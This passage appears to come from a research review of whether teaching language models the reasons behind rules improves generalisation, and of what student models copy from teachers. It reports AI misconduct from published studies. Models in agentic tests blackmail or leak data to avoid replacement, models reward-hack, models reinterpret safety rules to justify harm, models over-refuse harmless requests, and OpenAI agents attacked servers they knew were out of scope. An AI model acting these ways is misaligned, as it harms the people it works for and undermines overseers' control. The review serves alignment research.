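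T(both) − T(conversations only) − T(documents only) + T(neither).

Suppose a model picks the affordable option 50 percent of the time with neither kind of training, 55 percent after the conversations, 65 percent after the documents and 70 percent after both. The measure is 70 − 55 − 65 + 50 = 0. The conversations add 5 points with or without the documents, so the documents haven't changed what the model learns from the conversations.

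The measure was clearly positive in six of the twelve combinations of model and value, marginally positive in one, and indistinguishable from zero in five. Llama scored 16 points for American values but showed no sign of an effect for affordability. Baines and colleagues ran each case only once and had to reconstruct parts of the method, so some of the variation may be noise. Even so, a stated reason seems to steer the model only some of the time.

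### Conflicting examples and existing beliefs

Baines and colleagues also built a test in an invented world, where the model could rely less on its pretraining. The model assigns crews to trading runs. It could follow a charter that favors crews with fewer runs that year, or always choose the cheapest crew. The researchers first trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion weights, on documents about dispatchers with one of these motives, then on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice.

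When the motives later conflicted, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90 percent of the time, and the model trained on profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time. This is good evidence for the second premise when the examples are perfectly ambiguous.

The effect was easy to undo, however. When 164 of the examples (2 percent) favored profit, the charter model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, although its replies in conversation still endorsed the charter. Developers can rarely be sure that none of their examples favor the wrong behavior, so teaching a reason would be of limited use if it only helps when the examples favor neither side.

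A model's existing associations with a behavior can also weaken the effect of a stated reason. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied reward hacking, getting a high score by cheating, for example by making a program exit before the tests run. Models that learn to do this can become misaligned in other ways. To try to prevent this, Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented such cheating as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws.

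The model came to describe reward hacking favorably, even when challenged. But after reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. Putting a similar explanation in the prompt during reinforcement learning did prevent the cheating from leading to broader misalignment.

The documents worked better when they introduced a new association. Another set linked reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make an action right or wrong. Learning to cheat doesn't normally make the model more consequentialist, but it did after the model was trained on these documents. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can form new associations but don't easily override existing ones. The reasons for ordinary moral rules mostly agree with what a model learned in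 pretraining, which may be why teaching them has worked better.

### From conversations to blackmail

The third premise, that the model will act on the reason, matters most when the new case is very different from the examples. Agentic misalignment evaluations provide such cases through fictional workplace scenarios. A model handles a company's email, finds out that it may be replaced, and can try to prevent this by unethical means, such as blackmail or leaking company data.

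Li and colleagues wrote a specification about such motives. It explains how fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the ends justify the means. It also uses Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. They trained models on documents about the specification and then on single-turn conversations that followed it. For comparison, they trained other models only on the conversations, including written reasoning, as in the supervised stage of deliberative alignment.

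Baines and colleagues later remeasured the published models. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each model misbehaved, with the remeasured values in parentheses.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68 (67) | 54 (51) |
| Conversations with reasoning | 48 (48) | 14 (14) |
| Documents, then conversations with reasoning | 5 (3) | 7 (11) |

The documents made a large difference on Qwen2.5, but most of the improvement on Qwen3 came from the conversations. In the repeated measurement, the documents reduced Qwen3's misalignment only from 14 to 11 percent.

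Li and colleagues also varied the number of fine-tuning conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer conversations to reach a given level of misalignment, and Qwen3 needed 10 times fewer if the conversations included reasoning. These figures exclude the 41 million tokens of documents. With enough reasoning examples, Qwen3 got close to zero misalignment without the documents, so the evaluation could no longer distinguish the two methods, though a harder evaluation might.

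Teaching the specification helped some models generalize to cases unlike their training conversations, but those cases were new mainly in format and stakes. The evaluation tests self-preservation, which the specification discusses at length. The experiment also compares training with the documents to training without them, so it doesn't show whether the reasons in the documents caused the improvement.

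The timing of this training may also matter. In the cheese experiment, the model was trained on the specification documents before it was trained as an assistant. One reader worried that a model with an established identity might treat such documents as a description of how to appear. A researcher on the Li et al. paper confirmed that the agentic tests used models that were already assistants, because the aim was to see whether the method could improve the kind of models people use. The good results in those tests suggest that the order is not critical, at least for models of this size.

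### Reasons compared with more rules

Li and colleagues also compared three versions of the specification, all with the same five rules. The first stated the rules without explanation, the second added the values and motives behind each rule, and the third divided each rule into many subrules. The second and third versions were equally long, and the researchers trained on the same number of tokens for all three.

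Both additions reduced misalignment compared with the bare rules. They differed most clearly in what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify a harmful action. For example, a model might argue that its duty to prevent harm requires it to leak a confidential file.

| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 (%) | Policy misuse, Qwen3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
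| Bare rules | 20 | 6 |
| Rules with subrules | 12 | 2 |
| Rules with reasons | 2 | 0 |

This is the most direct evidence for teaching reasons, because the amount of training was the same. Reasons plausibly help here because someone who knows that a confidentiality rule exists to protect people who trusted the company will find it harder to read the rule as permission to expose those people.

However, the subrules also worked, which covering more cases would explain but giving reasons would not. The effects of reasons and coverage are hard to separate, because an explanation of why a rule exists usually mentions situations that the bare rule leaves out.

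Other evidence is mixed. In the risk-aversion experiment, describing the model's character helped, but adding worked examples usually did not. In at least one other experiment, stating the motivation for a rule made little difference.

### The right action with and without good reasons

A model can also learn a reason from responses that state it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with agentic misalignment after finding it in Claude 4. The researchers first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on near-copies of the evaluation. They generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI system could reach its goal by sabotage or other misconduct, and kept only the responses in which the model declined to do so.

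Training reduced the average rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent across three kinds of scenario (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), even though every training example showed the right action in a very similar situation.

The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and be open about uncertainty. They removed the instructions before training, as in context distillation. The actions in the examples were still correct, but the responses now discussed the ethics of the situation rather than only passing up the chance to misbehave.

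| Added training data | Tokens | Misconduct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Near-copies, right action | 30 million | 15 |
| Near-copies, right action and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3 |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1 |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1 |

The last row is the most striking. In these conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks how far to let automated defenses act without human approval. The assistant declines to choose a number, explains why the decision should involve the people responsible for the grid, and suggests ways to respond faster without giving up oversight. The assistant isn't at risk of replacement and has no opportunity to blackmail anyone.

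The model trained on advice also did better overall than the models trained on near-copies on an automated assessment covering many kinds of misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on near-copies, had a blackmail rate close to zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training on near-copies of an evaluation can therefore make the evaluation less informative without solving the underlying problem.

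The drop from 15 to 3 percent shows that something in the responses matters besides the action, though it may not be the reasons. Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 examples in each dataset and got similar results, so the amount of data doesn't explain the drop. But the extra instructions also called for honesty, transparency and deference to human decisions, which could have changed the model's general attitude.

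A second comparison has the same difficulty. To produce the advice data, Claude rewrote each response with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution in view. When the researchers skipped this step, the misconduct rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent. The rewriting could have improved the reasons, the advice itself or the tone, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

The success of the advice data also isn't evidence about whether teaching reasons helps, because the 85 million tokens of near-copies contained ethical reasoning too. The two datasets differed in the kind of situation they covered. The advice data may have worked so well because it covered many different dilemmas, or because the model couldn't fit it by learning a narrow habit such as "ignore the compromising email".

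### Documents and stories about the constitution

Kutasov and colleagues suspected that Claude 4 misbehaved because its safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations. They thought that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, where stories about an AI system threatened with shutdown often end badly. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI system a name other than Claude, which supports this idea.

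They therefore trained models on generated documents about the constitution, mixed with fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. The stories described the characters' thoughts, which could convey why they acted as they did. None were specifically about blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. In the best case, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents accounted for a 1.3- to 3-fold reduction.

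The role of the reasons is uncertain here too. Kutasov and colleagues wrote the stories to show healthy psychological habits, such as setting boundaries and handling self-criticism, but they say any stories about kind and ethical AI systems might have worked.

A model could also memorize the constitution without acting on it. To check, the researchers compared models trained on different document collections. Those that recalled more facts about the constitution also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less. This is encouraging, but training on more documents would probably improve both recall and behavior, even if knowing the constitution didn't cause the better behavior.

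A less encouraging result is that the models gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?" The gap remained after training on high-quality responses, and even Claude Opus 4.5 had it. A model may have learned the constitution partly as a set of facts about a character called Claude. The third premise requires more than that, since a person can know why vegetarians avoid meat and still eat it.

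### Whether the effect lasts

Developers usually follow these stages with a lot of reinforcement learning, which could erase what the model learned from the documents. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with four versions of a smaller Claude model. One had only ordinary fine-tuning, and the other three had also trained on constitution documents. All four then went through reinforcement learning, and the three trained on documents kept their advantage throughout.

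The reinforcement learning in this test used tasks that reward harmless behavior, so it encouraged the same behavior as the documents. Baines and colleagues used tasks that favored neither the charter nor profit. With supervised fine-tuning on these tasks, charter documents made a Gemma model follow the charter 34 percentage points more often than a control. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

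Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They acknowledge that their evaluations cover a finite set of situations, that most of the experiments used small and medium-sized Claude models, and that other companies' models may respond differently. They also say they don't fully understand why the methods work.

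### The subject of the documents or their content

If documents work by giving reasons, documents with bad content should not help. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a test of this. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which an AI system chooses the right action, and a second copy on the same number in which the AI system misbehaves. A third copy received no such documents. All three then had extensive training in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

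On multiple-choice questions close to the documents' content, the models ranked in the expected order. But in chat evaluations, the two sets of documents had similar effects on all but two tests. On one of those two, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AI systems did better. Both models did at least as well as the model trained on neither set. In agentic tests, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

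OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made AI alignment more salient to the models, regardless of how the AI systems in the documents behaved. If so, much of the benefit of midtraining might come from the documents' subject.

The study's design weakens it as evidence against teaching reasons. Its documents were separate fictional scenarios, not explanations of the model's own specification. OpenAI also left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so the later training contained no examples of good conduct. The argument for teaching reasons is about how a model extends examples, and here the documents had none to explain. Li and colleagues got their best results by combining documents with examples.

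A second experiment, in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026), separates subject from content more directly. The documents describe a "quarantine" mode, marked by an invented token. An AI system may misbehave in this mode for research purposes but behaves well outside it. The researchers then trained models to give dangerous advice in that mode and tested whether they misbehaved outside it. In control versions, the documents said that the mode makes the AI system talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or that it changes nothing.

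Compared with no documents, the relevant documents reduced dangerous advice outside the mode by an average of 31.5 percentage points, and the control documents reduced it by 9.3. For other kinds of misconduct, the reductions were 20.3 and 13.3 points, so control documents about topics such as baking produced about two thirds of the benefit of the relevant ones. With reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning, however, only the relevant documents worked.

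Content therefore matters, but midtraining that gives no relevant reason can produce part of the effect. A comparison without this control, such as one between documents and no documents, will tend to overstate how much the reasons help.

The title of the constitutional midtraining study by Cho, Tice and colleagues attributes the study's effects to the presence of the constitution's content. But a constitution contains rules, reasons for them and descriptions of a good character, and any of these might have produced them. Baines and colleagues report that the effects in that study were positive in several settings but weaker when models had to resist active pressure.

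### Rules that appear only in documents

A model that can act on what it reads should follow rules that its documents describe, even when no example demonstrates them. Baines and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on demonstrations of only five of the charter's seven clauses. The models followed those five almost perfectly, with or without charter documents. The table shows how often they followed the other two.

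| Model | Without charter documents (%) | With charter documents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 19 | 53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26 | 37 |

The documents helped, but not nearly enough. Many of them contained worked cases, and when the researchers replaced the cases for these two clauses with general descriptions, the improvement shrank. So some of what looked like learning from descriptions was learning from the worked cases.

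They found a similar problem with "Python 4", an invented version of the programming language. Documents described eight of its rules, and fine-tuning demonstrated four of them. During fine-tuning, the models came to use the other four less.

These cases are a hard and perhaps unfair test of whether teaching reasons helps, because the charter's clauses are conventions. Knowing that a run should go to the crew with fewer runs that year doesn't help anyone work out that registry rank breaks the final tie. The documents told the dispatcher to apply the charter exactly and gave no purpose that would connect the clauses, so a model could produce the missing clauses only by remembering them.

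Teaching the reasons for a rule should help most where the right answer follows from those reasons together with what the model has already learned. For example, Anthropic's constitution doesn't directly mention the blackmail scenarios, but a model that has understood the constitution's account of honesty and human oversight has most of what it needs to recognize that blackmail is wrong.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) describes training a larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, to show certain good traits in situations very different from its training, such as playing a therapist to a client with delusions. Training on sample conversations improved the model's behavior on all four tests, and training on synthetic documents improved it on most of them. Early versions of the documents taught the model to list the traits before it could reliably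 show them in conversation. The trait description that worked best also explained how to trade the traits off against one another and when not to follow them, but the researchers did not test whether these explanations made it work better.

### Separating a reason from more varied data

Adding reasons makes training data more varied, and variety helps by itself. Kutasov and colleagues found that adding descriptions of software tools and more varied prompts to harmlessness training reduced misconduct faster, even though the tools were useless for the task and gave the model no new reasons. Jagadeesh and colleagues got broad improvements by rewarding good conduct in many realistic situations. To show that the reasons themselves help, an experiment has to keep the variety the same and change only the reasons.

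Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, did something like this on a small scale. They trained models with 400 million weights to label requests as safe or unsafe. In one version, the model also wrote a one-sentence reason after its label. The label came first, so the reason could affect it only through training. Writing reasons raised accuracy by 4 percentage points, while writing an empty sentence of the same length had no effect.

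The gain was on requests like those in training. On harmless requests that looked harmful, the trained models raised false alarms 27 to 66 percent of the time. A larger model that only had instructions in its prompt did so 2 to 3 percent of the time. Teaching the reasons for a rule can therefore improve performance on familiar cases without producing a rule that works well on unfamiliar ones.

*Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) describes tasks on which training with written reasons made models perform worse. Replacing the reasons with blank text of the same length removed the harm, so the cause was the content of the reasons, not the extra length.

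The clinic's assistant shows what a better test could look like. The researchers would write two sets of documents with the same length, subjects and example cases, but one set would explain the phone rule by privacy and the other by the need to deliver bad news in person. Neither would mention the website. Both models would then train on the same calls and face two new cases:

| Request on the website | If the reason is privacy | If the reason is bad news |
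|---|---|---|
| A logged-in patient asks about a worrying result | answer | suggest an appointment |
| An anonymous visitor asks about a patient's normal result | decline | answer |

More varied data might make both models more cautious or more helpful, but it would not make them give opposite answers to the same requests. If the models gave opposite answers, the reason must have caused the difference. To check that the reason had changed what the model learned from the calls, the researchers would also need to train models on the documents without the calls, as in the formula that Baines and colleagues used.

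Nobody has yet given the same realistic safety rule two different reasons and tested the cases where those reasons imply different answers. The cheese experiment comes closest, but its documents promoted the same values that the test measured. The comparison between reasons and subrules used more realistic rules, but only one set of reasons.

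## What students copy besides the rule

Suppose a bank trains an assistant on a teacher model's answers so that it follows the rule "Don't recommend specific investments". Besides following the rule, the answers might all begin with "This isn't financial advice", which is a stylistic habit. The questions that the teacher declines might all mention a stock symbol, which would accidentally link stock symbols with refusals. The teacher might also hedge on every subject, a general trait that the rule doesn't mention. A student model could copy all three patterns, and each would help it pass a test with questions like those in training.

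### Style and format

In 2023, many developers were fine-tuning open models on ChatGPT's answers in the hope of matching it cheaply. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested how well this worked in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens, many of them from conversations users had shared online. Crowd workers who didn't know which model had written each answer rated about 70 percent of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

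On benchmarks of factual questions, coding and general knowledge, however, the students did no better than the models they started from, and training on more of ChatGPT's answers didn't help. In one example, a student's comparison of two learning algorithms had an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT's did, but it was completely wrong. The crowd workers probably missed such errors because the answers sounded confident and well organized.

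The students could learn more than style when the training data focused on one ability. A student trained on about 6,000 generated examples of factual questions came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on such questions.

These were weak models by current standards, and they trained on finished answers. Developers now often train students on a teacher's reasoning too, and the study by Ren and colleagues suggests that this can transfer much more if the student is capable enough. Students seem most likely to copy only the style when they can't reproduce how the teacher got its answer. This still happens, as with the risk-aversion baselines that reused an answer template without doing the calculation.

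This problem may affect rules more than facts, because people judge rule-following partly by how an answer is worded. The bank's assistant could write "This isn't financial advice, but most people in your position would buy shares in Toyota", and a grader that looks for the disclaimer would pass it. One control is to have a separate program reduce every answer to a plain statement of what it recommends, and grade only that statement. Another is to train a second student on answers that have the same style but whose recommendations ignore the rule. If the second student scores about as well as the first, the test is measuring style.

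### Accidental links between prompts and answers

Developers usually assemble a chatbot's training examples from many separate datasets, each meant to teach one behavior. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied datasets whose examples also share an incidental feature, such as a way of phrasing questions. The model may learn to produce the behavior whenever it encounters that feature.

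Their clearest example is Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published its training data. About 11,000 of its training prompts teach it to push back against users, for instance by correcting false assumptions. Roughly 250 of these ask about inventions, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and are paired with the answer that he didn't. After training, Tülu 3 also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod when the question had the same form.

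A test with only false claims would have missed this. Murray and colleagues retrained the model with different numbers of the false-invention examples, and every version rejected false claims more than 90 percent of the time. But the model also wrongly rejected true claims in the same format. It did so less often when its training included fewer false-invention examples, or some true ones with correct answers.

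The wanted behavior therefore didn't depend on the unwanted habit, and a model can have both. For example, when a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. The model had the right sum, but something about the question also triggered a rebuttal.

For the bank's assistant, a tester could vary the stock symbol and the request for a recommendation separately:

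| Question | If the student follows the rule | If it reacts to the stock symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Should I buy AAPL? | decline | decline |
| What company does AAPL stand for? | answer | decline |
| Which carmaker's shares should I buy? | decline | answer |
| What is a share? | answer | answer |

The second question tests for the accidental link and the third for the rule. A student that declines the first three may have learned both the link and the rule. Declining the second question would be a defect, but it wouldn't show that the student had failed to learn the rule.

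### Finding links that nobody suspected

A table like this works only if the tester already suspects the stock symbol. Murray and colleagues built a search tool, SURF, for finding unsuspected links. It needs only a description of the unwanted behavior and the ability to send prompts to the model:

1. A language model describes a large collection of prompts by their attributes, such as being in Russian or restricting the answer to yes or no.
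2. The program picks up to five attributes, and a language model writes a new prompt that has all of them. A round usually produces 360 prompts.
3. The model under test responds, and a judge scores each response from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the unwanted behavior.
4. The program keeps the highest-scoring prompts and uses their attributes more often in the next round.

The researchers ran this search on seven models, most of them leading models from late 2025, and examined 75 final prompts for each model and behavior. Haiku 4.5 contradicted the user without good reason on 52 percent of the prompts, GPT-5.1 on 23 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 on 9 percent. In the search for refusals, four of the models wrongly refused all the final prompts, while Opus 4.5 refused 1 percent. These figures greatly overstate how often the failures would occur in ordinary use, because the search selects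 prompts that cause them. But the failures weren't due only to the prompts' exact wording. The models generally still failed tens of percent of the time when the researchers rephrased prompts in 20 ways and sampled 100 responses to each version.

A second tool, TURF, searches the training data for the cause of an unwanted response feature. It finds the 1,000 most similar response features there and counts what their prompts have in common. Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code when a user asked an ordinary question in formal language. For this behavior, 831 of the 1,000 matches had prompts with highly formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85 percent of those uses come from a single coding dataset.

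Such links can also distort a test of something else, such as logic. The researchers rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the format of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which call for very short answers. The model's responses became 70 percent shorter on average, and its accuracy dropped by 14 percent. Qwen2-7B, which was trained differently, hardly changed when given the same rewritten questions. This comparison shows that the new format didn't simply make the questions harder.

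Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily remove these links. Tülu 3 had learned to respond to mathematical typesetting by writing as if it were running a software tool, and it still did so after reinforcement learning on mathematics. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* describes a more extreme, deliberately constructed case. The same questions appeared with either of two formatting tags, and reinforcement learning with one tag reduced performance with the other to zero.

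Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared three training methods and found that accidental correlations often made models worse, but not always. According to *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a classifier trained on two features that coincide usually relies on the stronger one. If a stock symbol is easier to detect than a request for a recommendation, the classifier may rely on the symbol even though the developer cares only about the request.

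### Subliminal learning

Even if the bank removed stock symbols from the training data and standardized the style, the student might still acquire something from the teacher that no reader could find in the teacher's answers. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. A teacher model is prompted to love owls and continues lists of random-looking numbers. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format, then train a student on the rest. The student starts from the same model as the teacher but without the instruction to love owls. When asked for its favorite animal, it often names the owl.

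Part of the explanation is mathematical. Let *d* be the change in weights that turned the starting model into the teacher, and suppose it is small. (An instruction in the prompt doesn't change the weights, so the argument applies directly only to a teacher that acquired its trait through training.) On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the starting model's by about J*d*, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student takes one training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJ*d*, where η is the step size. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

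*d* · (ηJᵀJ*d*) = η‖J*d*‖² ≥ 0.

The overlap is never negative, so the step can't point away from the teacher. It points partly toward the teacher whenever J*d* isn't zero, even if the input is unrelated to what the teacher learned. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, attribute a result of this kind to Cloud and colleagues. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, extend the argument to the teacher's original task. They also describe a student trained only to match a teacher's extra, meaningless outputs on random noise. The student classified handwritten digits much better than chance, even though it had never seen a digit or a label.

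The derivation covers one small step and doesn't predict the size of the effect. It also requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. If they don't, their outputs differ for many reasons besides what the teacher learned, and training the student to match the teacher's outputs won't necessarily move it in the direction *d*.

### How far subliminal learning reaches

In line with the theory, Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between different base models. Tang and colleagues later found that transfer can occur without a shared base model, though the effect is usually tiny. They trained many small students on number lists and looked at those that favored the target animal more than any control student did. Among these, the median gain in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points when student and teacher came from the same model, and 0.8 points when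 their models had different starting weights and a different order of training data.

Sharing a model with the teacher no longer gave students a consistent advantage when they trained on the teacher's probabilities instead of its written numbers. Those probabilities include small values for animal names even where the text mentions no animal. Removing the names from the calculation sharply reduced the transfer, so filtering only the text leaves in other information the student can learn from.

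The effect also depends heavily on how the student is trained. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. Feng and colleagues later showed that this difference depended largely on settings and data. After 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87 percent of the time, while one with all its weights trained did so 3 percent of the time. With 500,000 lists, both kinds of training transferred the preference strongly.

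Nief and colleagues also found that a test can miss a hidden trait if it uses a different system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) from the one used in training. They trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, with a system prompt that called the Qwen model ChatGPT. The trained model mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers when tested with that prompt, but in 0.9 percent with Qwen's usual one.

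Whether a trait transfers also depends on the kind of trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that a preference transfers if adding a single fixed pattern to the model's internal activity can produce it. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the standard method worked in only one of four models and failed for a more complex bias, the belief that AI is superior to humans.

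Yet Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, transferred a conditional rule. Their teacher answered in French if the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. Students trained on the teacher's number lists, which contained no names and no French, answered in French on 23.5 percent of prompts with a female name and on none of the others. A student can therefore acquire part of a rule from data that contains no examples of the rule in use. The transfer may be much weaker in ordinary distillation, because the main version of this experiment used the teacher's probabilities and kept only its most characteristic lists.

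This matters for context distillation, where the student usually starts as the same model as the teacher. If the bank's teacher is cautious about everything, its student might become cautious too, and decline to recommend investments, insurance or medicines. A developer could easily mistake this for the student applying the rule to new subjects.

The most direct control is a second student trained on the same teacher's answers to unrelated questions, such as ones about recipes or geography. If it declines investment questions as often as the first student, the investment examples weren't needed. Another control keeps the questions the same and changes the teacher. Dubiński and colleagues used this control with a teacher that had learned to count letters. A student trained on that teacher's answers to unrelated questions improved from 27.3 to 44.1 percent at counting letters. Another student,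 trained on the original model's answers to the same questions, scored 26.6 percent.

Developers could also have a model from a different family paraphrase the teacher's answers, changing the wording but keeping the decisions. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that paraphrasing destroys the hidden signal, as does shuffling the numbers. But shuffling may not always be enough. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often it used each number, 40 to 92 percent of the effect survived in some small models.

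*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that students also picked up aspects of their teacher's wording from an unrelated task with images and numbers. A student may therefore use its teacher's most common phrases even if they are removed from the training data.

### Traits from characters in stories

A student can also take on traits from characters its teacher writes about. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tested this by training a model to respond to user requests with short generated stories about people. It then tested the model in ordinary conversations unrelated to stories.

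In one experiment, GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 stories in which one person asks another for advice. Almost all were benign, but in 100 of them the adviser is helpful until the other person becomes insulting, and then gives subtly harmful advice. After training, the model gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one, so a test with only polite users would not have revealed the problem.

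The trained assistant imitates helpful characters more than dismissive ones. To measure this, the researchers gave each type of character a marker, an odd habit with no other purpose. When told not to do something, helpful characters start talking about bees and dismissive characters start talking about crows. The researchers also trained models with the markers swapped, in case one was easier to learn. The assistant showed the helpful characters' marker about 50 percent of the time and the dismissive characters' marker about 10 percent.

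The resemblance was less obvious in another experiment, where the characters differed only in the university named on their mugs, clothes or diplomas. The assistant adopted the marker of characters from elite universities, such as Stanford, 49.6 percent of the time, compared with 21.7 percent for characters from less prestigious ones. The researchers infer that the model represents its assistant character as more like people from elite universities. The model may instead give more weight to prestigious sources, though the researchers cite earlier work in which a source's credibility made little difference.

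When developers use stories to teach a constitution, the choice of characters can therefore matter as well as what the characters do. Suppose the bank's stories show a patient, polite adviser who never picks stocks. The assistant may also avoid picking stocks in ordinary tests because it resembles that adviser, without having learned that the rule applies to everyone who gives advice for the bank.

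Changing the assistant's personality would help separate these possibilities. When the researchers used a system prompt to make the trained assistant dismissive, it switched to the dismissive characters' marker. The bank could likewise tell its assistant to be brusque or sarcastic and ask it which shares to buy. If the brusque version names a company, the assistant has tied the rule to the adviser's personality. Giving an untrained model the same instruction would show whether brusqueness alone has that effect.

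## Whether a learned rule holds when training rewards breaking it

Suppose the bank's assistant passes all of these tests. It declines to recommend specific investments whether or not the question includes a stock symbol, and whether its tone is polite or brusque. The bank then trains it further on customer ratings, which are higher for answers that name a share to buy, and the assistant soon starts naming shares.

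This doesn't show that the assistant never learned the rule. Knowing a rule means being able to state it, applying it means acting on it in new cases, and keeping to it means still acting on it after training has rewarded something else. Tests of knowledge and application evaluate a network with its current weights. Further training changes those weights, so a network that applies a rule perfectly could later lose it.

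Requiring a network to keep following a rule when training rewards breaking it may be too strict a test of whether it learned the rule. Suppose developers take a network that adds correctly and reward it for following Kripke's "quus", under which 68 and 57 make 5. The network will start answering 5, but that wouldn't mean it had never learned to add. It is more informative to measure how quickly the network stops following the rule, and whether it also stops in cases where breaking the rule earns no reward.

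Developers sometimes reward rule violations by accident, so they still need learned rules to last. For example, if the tests for a coding task have a loophole, reinforcement learning rewards the model for using it. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) suggest in *It's Just a Small Weapon* that such rewards could be one factor in recent incidents where models broke rules they knew. In one, OpenAI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope.

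In earlier experiments, the effects of anti-scheming training and constitution training largely persisted through later reinforcement learning, but that later training did not reward the opposite behavior. Models rewarded for beneficial traits were also fairly resistant to fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Khursheed and colleagues tested what happens when training directly rewards breaking a rule.

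### Five rules in three versions

They used gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion weights that reasons in writing before it answers. Their constitution has five rules: never game an evaluation, be honest, don't help anyone cause serious harm, favor America, and prefer six listed cheeses to six others. The original model doesn't have the last two preferences, so they show clearly whether the training worked.

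The constitution came in three versions:

- The **bare** version states the rules without a reason.
- The **assigned** version adds that the rules bind the model because the constitution assigns them. If a user asks why, "My constitution says so" is a complete answer.
- The **value-grounded** version derives the other rules from loyalty to America. The model should avoid harm, for example, because other countries will adopt American AI only if they trust it.

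For each version, the researchers first trained a model on 25 million tokens of generated documents about the constitution. They then used context distillation with 5,104 questions and answers, some about the constitution and the rest about mathematics and coding. Finally, they trained the model with reinforcement learning, using a grader that checked its answers against the constitution.

The models then almost always chose the listed cheese and the American company. When asked why, the assigned model cited its constitution and the value-grounded model cited benefits to America. In agentic misalignment scenarios, however, the assigned model took harmful actions in 9.6 percent of samples and the bare model in 6.5 percent, compared with 2.4 percent for the original model.

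### Rewarding harmful answers

In one experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the models for answering harmful requests written in a particular disguise, and lowered the reward for harmful answers to the same requests in plain words. They tested the models on 313 disguised requests that were not used in this training. Before the training began, the original model gave harmful answers to 8 percent of these requests, and the constitution-trained models to at most 1.4 percent.

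In a variant, the constitution grader scored the answers to every request except the disguised harmful ones, so the model earned reward for following its constitution on all the others. The table shows the percentage of disguised requests that received a harmful answer. The range in the second row covers averages for different models, and the range in the last row covers single runs.

| Model and reward | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
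|---|---|---|
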